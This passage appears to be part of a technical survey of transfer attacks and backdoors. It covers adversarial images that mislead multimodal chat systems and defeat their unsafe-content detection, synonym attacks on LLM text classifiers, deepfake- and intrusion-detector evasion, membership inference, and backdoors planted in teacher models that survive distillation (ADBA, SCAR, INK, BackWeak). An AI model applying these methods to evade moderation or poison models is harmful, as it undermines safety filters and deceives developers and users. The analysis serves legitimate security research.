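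Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, did this with three versions of CLIP. Their attack takes a source image and a target image, and tries to make the victim describe the source as if it were the target. If $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $x'$ the altered source, the attack tries to raise two scores:

$$r_{\text{image}} = f(x') \cdot f(x_{\text{target}}), \qquad r_{\text{text}} = f(x') \cdot g(c_{\text{target}}) - f(x') \cdot g(c_{\text{source}})$$

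Here $c$ is a caption written by a language model. All the vectors have length 1, so each product is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The attack computes both scores for ten random crops on each of the three surrogates, then takes a gradient step to lower

$$L = -\mu_{\text{image}} + \lambda_1 \sigma^2_{\text{image}} + \alpha\left(-\mu_{\text{text}} + \lambda_2 \sigma^2_{\text{text}}\right)$$

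where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the 30 combinations. Penalising the variance discourages changes that work on only one encoder. The attack also compares vectors from several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last, and randomly disables parts of the encoders at each step. Without this random disabling, average success on six systems fell from 81.4% to 71.2%.

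The attack sends no queries to the victim models until the image is finished. When each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, it succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten systems. An earlier attack with the same three surrogates succeeded on 36.2%, so most of the improvement comes from using those surrogates better. The table shows how the success rate varied with this limit.

| Largest change per value | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Average of six systems | Best earlier attack, same six |
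|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 52.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 47.7% | 34.3% |
| 12/255 | 64.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 60.2% |
| 16/255 | 77.2% | 81.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 69.7% |

Nie and colleagues call all ten systems commercial, but they also list at least four of them as open-weight models. Anyone can download the parameters of those four, so an attacker could compute exact gradients for them. The results for GPT, Claude and Gemini are better evidence about black-box attacks, and they are about as high as the rest.

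Success is defined more loosely here than for a classifier. The victim model describes both the altered image and the target, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5. The language model is told that 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. In one example, the source image showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field. Several systems described the altered image as sheep inside a truck or trailer, sometimes with the boat maker's name on it.

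When Nie and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the success rate fell, and at the strictest settings it was close to zero for many of the 19 models tested. The attack can therefore change the main subject of a description much more reliably than it can reproduce the target scene.

For some purposes, an attack only needs to change the subject that the victim model identifies in an image. One content-moderation test measured success by whether the victim classified images as unsafe, rather than by a similarity rating. The attack reduced the share of unsafe images detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Longer reasoning didn't reliably protect against the attack, and in a separate test on GPT-5.5 it raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 70%.

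The attack requires no training, but each image takes about 245 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, or 68 hours for 1,000 images. Using three crops instead of ten reduces the time to 86 seconds per image and lowers average success on the six systems from 81.4% to 71.7%. The faster setting is better for an attacker with many images to choose from, because it takes 120 seconds per success instead of 301.

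Nie and colleagues showed that attacks built with public surrogates work on chat systems. They compared their attack only with other transfer attacks, so their results don't show how many queries a direct attack would need. In a direct attack, the attacker would have to turn each written answer into a score before choosing the next change, and would pay for every answer.

### Text classifiers whose labels vary

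Attacks on text usually replace words with synonyms. A surrogate can help identify which words to replace, but training one on a language model's answers is awkward because the labels vary in wording and number. A model told to choose from six emotions, including "joy" and "love", may answer "happy", which isn't on the list. Other classifiers return one label for some texts and several for others.

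Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, deal with this by grouping the answers into a few broad categories. Their attack, TDOA, works as follows:

1. The attacker collects 50 texts and has the victim label them.
2. A public language model turns each text, and the label or labels it received, into vectors. The attacker joins these into one vector per text.
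3. A clustering algorithm sorts the 50 vectors into three groups. "Joy", "love" and "happy" should mostly end up in the same group.
4. The attacker trains a surrogate to predict a text's group.
5. For each text to be attacked, the attacker finds the group whose average vector is furthest from the text's own, and uses the surrogate to push the text towards it.

To choose which words to replace, TDOA deletes each word $w$ from the text $T$ in turn and measures the effect on the surrogate's probability for the furthest group:

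$$\text{priority}(w) = P(\text{furthest} \mid T \text{ without } w) - P(\text{furthest} \mid T)$$

In a complaint about awful food, the words "hate" and "awful" rank highest. TDOA replaces the highest-ranked word with whichever synonym raises the probability most, then moves to the next word. It stops when the surrogate's prediction changes or when the text's similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

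The table gives results for two OpenAI models on two datasets, Twitter messages grouped by six emotions and film reviews grouped by five levels of approval. The last column shows CE Attack, which queries the victim model directly and had the highest success rate of the five rivals in every row.

| Victim and texts | TDOA, one query | TDOA, five queries | CE Attack, with average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
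| GPT-4o, emotions | 40.8% | 63.7% | 58.0%, 16.9 |
| GPT-4.1, emotions | 50.3% | 75.2% | 60.3%, 15.2 |
| GPT-4o, film reviews | 32.0% | 56.1% | 55.6%, 12.1 |
| GPT-4.1, film reviews | 50.8% | 80.7% | 66.8%, 16.2 |

The paper's headline figure of 50.81% with one query per text is the result for GPT-4.1 on film reviews. It leaves out the 50 queries that label the training texts. Including them, TDOA needs fewer queries per success than CE Attack from the fifth text onwards:

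$$\frac{50 + 5}{0.508 \times 5} \approx 21.7 \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{16.2}{0.668} \approx 24.3$$

This break-even point is lower than in any of the image examples because the surrogate needs so few labels. But with one query, TDOA fails on more texts than CE Attack. Submitting five candidates from the surrogate instead of one gives the highest success rate in all four rows and uses fewer than half as many queries as CE Attack. As with the hybrid attacks on images, a few checks against the victim make up for many of the surrogate's errors.

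It is less clear how much the surrogate learns. Wang and colleagues report training a 12-layer network on the 50 texts for three passes in batches of 32, which is two batches per pass and only six parameter updates in total. They found that using Anthropic's Claude as the surrogate worked considerably worse, which suggests the small surrogate contributes something. But they don't report how often random synonym swaps would change the victim's answer. On the film reviews, a change from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success, and a language model might make that change after almost any edit.

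Increasing the number of groups from two to four raised average success against the language models from 38.0% to 50.4%, but made the altered texts less similar to the originals. A simple defence, in which another language model paraphrases each text before classification, reduced one-query success on the emotion messages from 40.8% to 21.4% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% for GPT-4.1. The defence made less difference on film reviews.

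### Deepfake detectors

Public surrogates worked well on multimodal systems, probably because those systems and CLIP both learn to recognise the objects in a picture. Deepfake detectors instead rely on faint traces left by image-generating software, such as unusual fine texture or the edge where a new face meets the original head. Two detectors can be equally accurate while relying on different traces.

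*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attacks transfer between such detectors. The three surrogates were convolutional networks, and the two victims were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with each other. All five started from public ImageNet models and were then trained on the same deepfake collection. The shared training data favoured the attack, since an attacker would rarely have the data used to train the victim.

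The attacks had to make generated faces pass as real. The table covers attacks on one of the transformers, ViT-B/16, using 693 high-quality images. A forward pass is one run of an image through all three surrogates.

| Attack | Fooled at least one surrogate | Fooled the victim | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 99.4% | 2.2% | 300 |
| SINI-FGSM | 99.9% | 3.4% | 300 |
| MS-GAGA | 99.9% | 3.9% | About 4,000 |
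| MI-FGSM | 99.7% | 4.1% | 300 |
| TI-FGSM | 87.3% | 8.8% | 300 |
| AutoAttack's version of PGD | 100% | 14.9% | About 5,000 |
| ARMOR | 100% | 28.3% | About 9,500 |
| ARMOR++ | 100% | 32.1% | About 13,400 |

The first four attacks fooled a surrogate on more than 99% of images and the victim on fewer than 5%. Even these low figures may overstate transfer, because the paper's definition of success includes any altered image the victim gets wrong, and ViT-B/16 already got about 2.5% of unaltered images wrong. DI-FGSM's 2.2% would then be no better than sending the original image. However, the figures aren't fully consistent, since some other attacks in the same test succeeded on only 0.2% of images, well below that error rate.

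An attacker could not have predicted this from results on the surrogates alone. TI-FGSM did worst on the surrogates of all the attacks in the table, but it transferred better than the four attacks that almost always fooled a surrogate. Transfer to an undefended ImageNet classifier can be far higher. It reached 90.1% in one of Djilani and colleagues' tests, which permitted half as much change.

ARMOR++, the attack that Korgialas and colleagues propose, improves transfer by combining five kinds of change to the image. These include altering a few sensitive pixels, bending the image slightly, and using gradients computed on copies with altered frequencies or shuffled blocks. One language model that can read images picks regions to concentrate on, and another adjusts the settings after each round. A search then mixes the five results in the proportions that best fool the surrogates. On lower-quality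 images, ARMOR++ fooled ViT-B/16 44.3% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version that weighted all five changes equally and kept its settings fixed.

The comparison with simpler attacks isn't entirely even, because those attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, while ARMOR++ may raise its limit to 16/255 when it stops making progress. The lead of ARMOR++ over the original ARMOR on high-quality images is within the margin of error.

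ARMOR++ takes about 75 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, plus seven calls to 32-billion-parameter language models. At a success rate of 32.1%, it averages almost four minutes per success, excluding the language model calls. TI-FGSM needs fewer forward passes per success than ARMOR++, about 3,400 compared with 42,000, but this average is less useful to an attacker who needs one particular image to pass and can't substitute an easier one.

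These results don't show whether attacking the victim models directly would do better. Korgialas and colleagues included the Square Attack and two other query-based methods in the comparison, but ran them on the surrogates without access to the victim models. These methods' success rates of 0.5% or less on ViT-B/16 therefore also measure transfer.

### Network traffic

Intrusion-detection systems classify each network connection as normal or malicious from a table of measurements, such as the number of packets sent and the time between them. Developers have begun to try language models for this task by writing the measurements out as text. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attacked seven such models and two conventional classifiers with adversarial examples made without querying any of them.

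The surrogate was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. It was trained on public labelled data, without the victim models' outputs. Li then generated over 500,000 adversarial examples from five traffic datasets published between 1999 and 2022.

An attacker can't alter every measurement in the table. Li divides them into those that the sender controls directly, those that the sender can only influence, and those that depend on the other computer or the network. The attacks change only the first group, which contains 20 of 41 measurements in the oldest collection and 27 of 83 in one of the newest. If $D$ is this group and $\varepsilon$ the limit, the permitted inputs are those with

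$$|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for } i \in D, \qquad x'_i = x_i \;\text{ for all other } i$$

This is more realistic than changing everything, but a permitted input may still not match any real connection. It could contain a fractional number of packets, or a total size that is inconsistent with the average packet size. Li also didn't check whether the altered traffic would still do any harm.

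The results depend on the traffic collection and the conventional classifier used for comparison. On some collections, similarity between surrogate and victim is a poor guide to transfer. LightGBM is built from decision trees, like the surrogate XGBoost, but attacks made on XGBoost succeeded more often on LightGBM than on the language models in only one of the five collections, by a factor of 1.43. They succeeded about equally often on both in two collections, and more often on the language models in the other two, by factors of 1.4 and 7.2.

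Li also compares the language models with the average of LightGBM and a neural network. The language models were more vulnerable than this average on all five collections, with a p-value of 0.031. A one-sided version of this test cannot give a lower value with five collections, because all five results would fall in the predicted direction by chance once in 32 times. The p-value therefore adds no information beyond the fact that all five results agree, and the average obscures the collection on which LightGBM was the more vulnerable model.

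The attacker's search method on the surrogate made a more consistent difference. Li tried a version of projected gradient descent, NES and a greedy search that changes one measurement at a time. The first two transferred better than the greedy search in all 27 combinations of language model and traffic collection, and in nine of ten combinations with a conventional classifier. They spread the change over many measurements, which seems to make them less dependent on the surrogate's exact thresholds.

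Decision trees have no useful gradient, so even with full access to the surrogate, the attacker has to estimate one from differences in its output. For projected gradient descent, the attacker shifts each measurement by 0.001 of its range. A tree's output changes only when a measurement crosses a threshold, so many of these differences are probably zero, as they are for an attacker who sees only labels. NES is more likely to cross a threshold because it shifts all the measurements at once and by larger amounts. NES takes 410 evaluations of the surrogate per example, but XGBoost runs quickly on an ordinary computer, so this attack takes the least computation per input of the four transfer attacks.

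### Membership inference

In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's file, and tries to find out, without altering it, whether it was in the victim model's training set. Models tend to give the correct label a higher probability for records they were trained on. But they also give it a high probability for easy records they weren't trained on, so the attacker needs to know what probability would be normal for this particular record.

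Shadow models provide that comparison. The attacker trains many models in the way the victim was probably trained, half of them on data that include the record and half on data that don't. If $s$ is the victim's score for the record, the attacker computes

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{record included})}{p(s \mid \text{record left out})}$$

from the scores of the two groups of shadow models, and concludes that the record was in the training set if $\Lambda$ is large. A shadow model is a surrogate that imitates the victim's training instead of its answers. The attacker therefore needs similar data and a good guess at the architecture and training method, but only one query to the victim per record.

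Quantile regression replaces all the shadow models with one smaller model. The attacker collects records that were certainly not in the training set, for example because they are too recent, and asks the victim for its scores on them. The new model then learns to predict, from a record's contents, a level $q$ that only 1% of such scores exceed. Its loss for a score $s$ is

$$\ell = \max\big(0.99\,(s - q),\; 0.01\,(q - s)\big)$$

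The loss is 99 times as large when the predicted level is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so it is lowest when 1% of the scores lie above $q$. The attacker then flags any record whose score exceeds its predicted level. This wrongly flags about 1% of records from outside the training set, provided they resemble the ones the attacker collected.

Quantile regression replaces computing time with queries. Suppose the victim model takes an hour to train and the alternative is an attack with 64 shadow models. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for a graphics card, training the shadow models would cost $128 and take 64 hours on one card. Quantile regression with 10,000 reference records would cost about $13 in queries at the price Juuti and colleagues paid for Google's service. The queries would take 17 minutes at a tenth of a second per answer, and training the small model would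 add a little more time.

Quantile regression takes less compute than shadow models and doesn't need the victim's parameters, architecture or training procedure. It needs the victim's scores, but many services return only labels. It also needs enough records known to be outside the training set, which are hard to find if the victim's developer collected most of what is publicly available. Because it learns only from such records, it can't estimate how much a particular record's score would rise if the victim had trained on it. Shadow models can estimate this, so they may identify members that quantile regression misses.

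## Backdoors built by simulating distillation, 2021 to 2025

An attacker who publishes a tampered teacher has to imitate in advance the developer's distillation of a student on clean data, whereas the shadow models used in membership inference imitate a training run that has already happened. The attack succeeds if the student classifies ordinary images correctly but gives any image with the trigger a label the attacker chose, called the target label.

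### Why ordinary backdoors usually die out

The developer's distillation loss is a sum over clean images, so it doesn't depend on how the teacher responds to the trigger. Two teachers that give the same outputs on every clean image will therefore produce the same student, even if only one of them has a backdoor. A backdoor can reach the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs on clean images or exploits a weakness that the student would acquire anyway.

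*INK* (2023) reports that four ordinary backdoors mostly failed to transfer under several distillation set-ups. These attacks poison training data, and the attacker has no access to the developer's data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) finds that existing backdoors for language models don't transfer effectively either.

Distillation without real data is an exception. The developer trains the student on artificial inputs, which may not be clean in the same sense. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* tested ten kinds of trigger. Depending on the distillation method, between three and eight of them transferred with a success rate above 90%.

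Ideally, the attacker would adjust the teacher until the developer's student had the backdoor. Wang and Zhao write that student's parameters as

$$\theta_S^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta_S} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_V}\big[\mathcal{L}_S(T, S, x, y)\big]$$

where $T$ is the teacher, $S$ the student, $D_V$ the developer's data and $\mathcal{L}_S$ the developer's distillation loss. The attacker controls only $T$ and can't compute this minimum, because the developer has yet to choose everything else. Simulated distillation replaces each unknown with the attacker's own choice.

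### ADBA

Ge and colleagues introduced this approach in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021). Their attack, ADBA, distils a surrogate student while it builds the teacher, and treats the trigger as something to optimise too. If $\mu$ is the trigger pattern and $y_t$ the target label, the main loss terms are, in simplified form:

$$\text{surrogate:} \quad \min_S \; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

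$$\text{teacher and trigger:} \quad \min_{T,\,\mu} \; \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(T(x+\mu), y_t) + \mathrm{CE}(S(x+\mu), y_t)$$

The surrogate is trained only on clean images, as the real student will be. The first term of the second line keeps the teacher accurate, the second gives it the backdoor, and the third measures whether the backdoor also works on the surrogate. The teacher's parameters don't appear in the third term, so the attacker lowers it by changing the trigger. The surrogate thus influences the teacher through the trigger.

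Ge and colleagues report average success rates of 95.92% on MNIST, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on a set of traffic signs, against students with several architectures. When they varied the developer's distillation settings, the averages were 91.72% on MNIST and 92.37% on CIFAR-10. Training the teacher took 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 70 on the traffic signs, compared with almost 200 for normal training. But each of these epochs takes more computation than a normal one because it also includes training the surrogate and the trigger.

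Wang and Zhao later tested ADBA with the training data split in half between attacker and developer. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded on 89.8% to 96.8% of triggered images across three students and three distillation methods. But the teacher's accuracy was only 73.75%, compared with 90.63% for an untampered one. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, tampering lowered the teacher's accuracy from 74.09% to 27.34%, and few developers would choose a teacher with such low accuracy.

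ADBA may not always reduce accuracy this much. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started from an ADBA teacher, adjusted only its last layer and got 90.58% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their attacker had the whole training set, and the settings may also have differed.

### A backdoor that sleeps in the teacher

An ADBA teacher responds to its own trigger, so anyone who tests it for backdoors may find one. Chen and colleagues assume that the platform hosting the model runs such tests before releasing it. Wang and Zhao think this is optimistic, because platforms often lack the resources to check how models behave. A careful developer could still run the tests.

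Chen and colleagues first tried to hide an ADBA backdoor by fine-tuning the teacher until, on triggered images, the correct label's logit was slightly higher than the target label's. They hoped that distillation would shift the boundary enough to bring the backdoor back. This often worked when the student was MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network. It mostly failed with EfficientViT, a small vision transformer, and failed with every student on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Chen and colleagues suggest the fine-tuning failed because it used only the teacher's outputs and no information about distillation.

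Their attack, SCAR, uses that information. Let $\theta$ be the teacher's parameters and $\omega$ the surrogate's. The inner problem is ordinary distillation on clean images:

$$\omega^{*}(\theta) = \arg\min_{\omega} \; \mathrm{CE}(S_\omega(x), y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(T_\theta(x)\,\|\,S_\omega(x)\big)$$

The outer problem chooses the teacher, with four equally weighted terms:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathrm{CE}(T_\theta(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(T_\theta(x+\mu), y) + \mathrm{CE}(S_{\omega^{*}}(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(S_{\omega^{*}}(x+\mu), y_t)$$

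The second and fourth terms give the same triggered image different labels. The teacher learns to classify it correctly, while the surrogate should return the target label.

The fourth term depends on the teacher only through what the surrogate learns from it, so the attacker has to distill a surrogate from each new version of the teacher to evaluate that version. In each of 200 outer rounds, SCAR therefore restarts the surrogate from random parameters, trains it for 20 inner steps and then updates the teacher once. The surrogate reaches about 85% accuracy by the end of the inner steps. Twenty updates on single batches would hardly get a new network that far, so each step is probably a full pass through the training data.

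SCAR also fixes its trigger before the attacker tampers with anything. The attacker trains a normal teacher, distils a normal student from it, and searches for a small pattern that pushes both models' predictions towards the target label. Wang and Zhao object that such a pattern can fool models nobody has tampered with.

### How the attacker gets a gradient through distillation

To improve the teacher, the attacker needs the gradient of the outer loss with respect to $\theta$. Back-propagation gives two parts of it. The first, $g_\theta$, is the direct effect of the teacher's parameters on the first two terms of the loss, and the second, $g_\omega$, is the effect of the surrogate's parameters on the last two. The attacker still needs to know how the distilled surrogate would change if the teacher changed slightly.

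SCAR finds this link by implicit differentiation. When the surrogate has finished training, the gradient of the inner loss with respect to $\omega$ is zero. A small change to the teacher makes that gradient non-zero, and the surrogate has to move until it is zero again. Let $H$ be the Hessian, a table showing how each component of this gradient changes with each surrogate parameter, and let $B$ be the corresponding table for the teacher's parameters. The two effects must cancel, so

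$$H\,\frac{\partial \omega^{*}}{\partial \theta} + B = 0, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = g_\theta - B^{\top} H^{-1} g_\omega$$

The surrogate was ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. Its Hessian would have more than $10^{14}$ entries and take up roughly 500 terabytes. SCAR avoids building it by repeating a simple update, starting from $v_0 = 0$:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n - \epsilon H v_n + g_\omega$$

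where $\epsilon$ is the inner learning rate. If the updates settle down, they do so where $\epsilon H v = g_\omega$, so $\epsilon v$ is the required $H^{-1} g_\omega$. Back-propagation can compute the product $Hv$ without storing $H$. SCAR stops after 100 updates.

The accuracy of the approximation depends on the curvature of the surrogate's loss. In a direction with curvature $h$, 100 updates recover a share $1-(1-\epsilon h)^{100}$ of the correct value. This is 99% if $\epsilon h = 0.05$ but under 10% if $\epsilon h = 0.001$, so the estimate largely misses directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The derivation also assumes that the surrogate has finished training and that $H$ has an inverse, which Chen and colleagues justify by assuming a strictly convex loss. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and 20 steps leave the surrogate only partly trained, so the gradient is a heuristic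 that has to be justified by the experiments.

### What the simulation costs

Chen and colleagues measured 20.75 hours for SCAR on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 teacher on one RTX 4090, and Wang and Zhao give the same figure. Chen and colleagues also report 59.04 hours for the ImageNet subset. Both figures cover only the nested optimisation and exclude training the normal teacher and student and finding the trigger.

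A rough formula shows where the time goes. Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be the costs of running one image through the teacher and the surrogate. A gradient step again counts as three forward passes, and a product $Hv$ costs about twice as much. With $R$ outer rounds, $J$ inner steps on $b$ images each, and $K$ updates of $v$ on $m$ images each, the total is about

$$R\,\big[\,J b\,(3 f_S + f_T) + 6 K m f_S + 6 m\,(f_S + f_T)\,\big]$$

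The first term covers the distillation, the second covers the estimate of $H^{-1} g_\omega$, and the small third term covers the outer loss's own gradients. Doubling the inner steps doubles only the first term. Doubling the size of the surrogate nearly doubles the total, while a larger teacher matters less because it only runs forward passes during the inner steps. Memory doesn't grow with $J$, though it would if the attacker back-propagated through the whole distillation.

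Chen and colleagues attribute most of the running time to the 100 updates of $v$. More inner steps don't seem worthwhile, since the success rate on a MobileNet-V2 student was 99.94% with 20 steps and 99.69% with 40.

On CIFAR-10, each outer round took a little over six minutes. The ImageNet subset has half as many images, each with 49 times as many pixels, but a round took only 2.8 times as long. Much of the reason is probably that networks for large photographs usually shrink them in the first few layers.

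At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for a graphics card, the two runs would cost about $42 and $118. The runs are slow for researchers who want to repeat the experiment many times, but they would hardly deter an attacker who needs only one teacher. The formula makes the attack look less practical for large models, because every outer round requires another distillation.

### When the real student differs from the surrogate

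None of the students in SCAR's main tests had the surrogate's architecture. Chen and colleagues also used three distillation methods. Response-based distillation, the only one used in the simulation, matches the teacher's outputs. Feature-based distillation matches its internal activations, and relation-based distillation matches relationships, for example between the outputs for different images. The table gives the success rate on each student, first for SCAR and then for the fine-tuned version of ADBA.

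| Data and distillation method | MobileNet-V2 | ShuffleNet-V2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, response | 99.9% / 92.9% | 99.0% / 81.0% | 86.3% / 30.6% |
| CIFAR-10, feature | 99.9% / 98.5% | 98.2% / 49.3% | 77.3% / 31.2% |
| CIFAR-10, relation | 99.9% / 98.7% | 98.4% / 71.0% | 90.1% / 34.8% |
| ImageNet subset, response | 81.7% / 45.4% | 72.9% / 37.5% | 53.6% / 13.3% |
| ImageNet subset, feature | 74.3% / 37.9% | 57.6% / 24.6% | 53.0% / 36.2% |
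| ImageNet subset, relation | 92.0% / 42.6% | 62.6% / 20.1% | 61.2% / 19.2% |

The SCAR teachers themselves gave the target label to only 1.5% of triggered CIFAR-10 images and 2.1% of triggered ImageNet images. Their accuracy was 1.7 points lower than an untampered teacher's on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 points lower on the ImageNet subset.

On CIFAR-10, the student's architecture affected attack success more than the distillation method did. EfficientViT, the student least like the convolutional surrogate, was always the hardest to attack. With VGG-19 and vision transformer teachers, success rates on the three students ranged from 72.6% to 99.7%. Chen and colleagues also tried four surrogate architectures and got success rates above 95% with all of them, but they tested these only on MobileNet-V2, the easiest student to attack. They reported no error bars, so small differences are unreliable.

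Changing the distillation data reduced the attack's success more. In the main tests, the developer distilled on the attacker's own training set. When the developer instead used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but different pictures, success on MobileNet-V2 fell to between 54.8% and 75.6%. Chen and colleagues dismiss this case as ineffective distillation because the teacher's accuracy on the new pictures was only 68.8%. But the students were more accurate than the teacher, at 72% to 76%, so a developer with such data might well use the students.

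Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small patterns that make a model assign every image to one class, failed to identify the backdoor's target label on any of the three teacher architectures, and so did a newer method of the same kind. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the student as well, though they don't report running these detectors on one. Processing the student's inputs to remove triggers reduced the attack's success rate from above 99% to between 53% and 76%, but also lowered accuracy by seven to nine percentage points.

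### What simulation adds

The best argument for simulation is that the attacker optimises directly for a backdoor in a student, instead of for a property of the teacher that might lead to one. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the surrogate from SCAR and fine-tuning the teacher with the same trigger. With response-based distillation on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell most on the students that were hardest to attack. It fell from 99.9% to 82.9% on MobileNet-V2, from 99.0% to 51.6% on ShuffleNet-V2 and from 86.3% to 31.4% on EfficientViT.

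Replacing the optimised trigger reduced SCAR's success rate even more. With a fixed white patch, the attack succeeded on at most 2.1% of images on any student, despite the full simulation. With three image-sized triggers from earlier attacks, it succeeded on at most 21.2%. Apparently, simulation can strengthen a trigger that already suits the student but can't make an arbitrary one transfer.

Chen and colleagues explain this by supposing that the teacher learns both a weakness to the trigger, tied to the features it uses for ordinary images, and a separate resistance that hides the weakness. In their account, clean data pass on the weakness but not the resistance. They support this with a proposition about information, but they assume that the student inherits only the part tied to ordinary features. They then prove that the teacher holds at least as much information about the backdoor as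 the student, which doesn't show that the student will misclassify anything.

### The same method as a defence against copying

Researchers have adapted simulated distillation to other settings. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024) applies it to text, using a shadow model. *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a shadow model to defend a deployed image classifier against people who copy it through its answers. The owner slightly poisons those answers so that a copy trained on them has a backdoor the owner can trigger.

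The owner can't add a trigger to the copier's images and, in this scenario, doesn't retrain the whole model. HoneypotNet replaces only the final classification layer, with a new layer $H$. Each of its 30 rounds has three steps:

1. A small surrogate learns from $H$'s answers to ordinary images, as a copier's model would.
2. The owner adjusts a trigger $\mu$ to make the surrogate return the target label.
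3. The owner adjusts $H$ to keep the original model's answers on ordinary images while associating the trigger with the target label.

If $F$ is the original model, the third step minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(H(x), F(x)) + \mathrm{CE}(H(x+\mu), y_t)$$

This is also a nested problem, but Wang and colleagues alternate between its parts and never estimate how a change to $H$ would alter the distilled surrogate, so they need no Hessian. Each step lasts five epochs on at most 5,000 images. The surrogate therefore trains on at most 750,000 images, counting repeats, which is equivalent to 15 passes through CIFAR-10.

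The defence was tested on four image datasets against five copying methods, with 30,000 queries each. The trigger worked on 57.0% to 92.4% of images sent to the copies, and the defence lowered the copies' accuracy by at most 4.7 points. The simulation used images from a different collection than the copiers did, which is a harder condition than in SCAR's main tests. The defence also worked against a copier who saw only labels, with success rates of at least 78.6%, so the backdoor doesn't depend on the exact probabilities.

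An owner could use the trigger to prove that a suspect model is a copy, or to disable the copy. Wang and colleagues suggest treating a model as copied if it gives the target label to more than about 10% of triggered images from other classes. This test would wrongly implicate the developer of an independent model that happened to respond to the trigger in the same way. The trigger can also affect the owner's own service. On CIFAR-10, the protected model's response to the trigger rose abruptly when Wang and colleagues made it larger than 6 × 6 pixels.

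The trigger could work well on copies whose architecture differed from that of the surrogate, a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 59.2% of images for ResNet-18 copies, 97.2% for VGG-16 copies and 51.7% for DenseNet-121 copies, which were the most resistant. Wang and colleagues attribute VGG-16's result to its lower robustness, which fits the earlier finding that transfer depends on the target's vulnerability as well as on the surrogate.

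## Backdoors without a surrogate student, 2023 to 2026

An attacker can skip simulated distillation if the developer's clean data will transfer the backdoor to the student. The attacker can arrange this by choosing a trigger that some clean images already contain, or by tampering with the teacher so that its outputs shift slightly on ordinary images.

### A trigger that clean data already contains

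*INK* uses image contrast as the trigger. In its scenario, the developer trains both the teacher and the student. The teacher learns from a large set of untrusted images and the student from a smaller trusted set. The developer hopes that any backdoor in the teacher will not pass to the student during distillation. The attacker can alter only a small part of the untrusted set.

For an image with $n$ pixels of grey value $g_i$ and mean $\bar g$, the attacker computes the variance

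$$V(x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - \bar g)^2$$

and finds the threshold that only 1% of images exceed. Changing the labels of those images to the target label teaches the model that very high contrast means the target class. Some of the trusted images also exceed the threshold. The teacher gives them the target label during distillation, and the student learns the same rule. To use the backdoor, the attacker raises an image's contrast past the threshold.

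On CIFAR-10, INK worked on 99.0% to 99.8% of images across four kinds of distillation, including one with a different student architecture and one with CINIC-10 as the trusted data. Four ordinary backdoors worked on at most 3.5%. On traffic signs, INK reached 99.9% and 100% in two set-ups but only 85.3% when teacher and student shared both architecture and data, so the paper's claim of more than 98% after distillation doesn't hold in every set-up.

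The paper also offers a proof that contrast has nearly the same distribution in every standardised dataset, but the proof assumes that the pixels of an image are independent draws from one normal distribution. If they were, the variance of a 32 × 32 pixel image would typically differ from the average by only about 4%. Real photographs vary far more, from almost uniform to starkly black and white, so the case for transfer rests on the experiments.

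A second version of the attack does not change the labels. The attacker distorts some images of the target class until a local, untampered model no longer recognises them, then raises their contrast, so that contrast becomes the easiest clue to their class. The attack succeeded on 94.3% to 98.8% of images after distillation. The local model is a surrogate for the teacher, and in these tests it had the same architecture as the teacher.

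### Gentle fine-tuning

INK's trigger has to be common in the developer's data. BackWeak, the attack that Wang and Zhao published in November 2025, uses a faint pattern that clean images don't contain. It has four stages:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary teacher.
2. The attacker searches for a pattern that nudges this teacher towards the target label while changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Whenever the pattern alone flips 5% of images or more, the search stops strengthening it.
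3. The attacker adds randomly flipped and cropped copies of the pattern to 30% of the training images and gives these images the target label.
4. The attacker fine-tunes the teacher on the result, keeping its last layer fixed and using a hundredth of the original learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

The second stage is meant to produce what Wang and Zhao call a weak trigger. If $p_0$ is the share of clean images to which an untampered model $f$ gives the target label $y_t$, a trigger $\eta$ is weak when

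$$\Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = y_t\big] \le p_0 + 0.1$$

A universal adversarial perturbation is the opposite case, a fixed pattern that fools an untampered model on most inputs.

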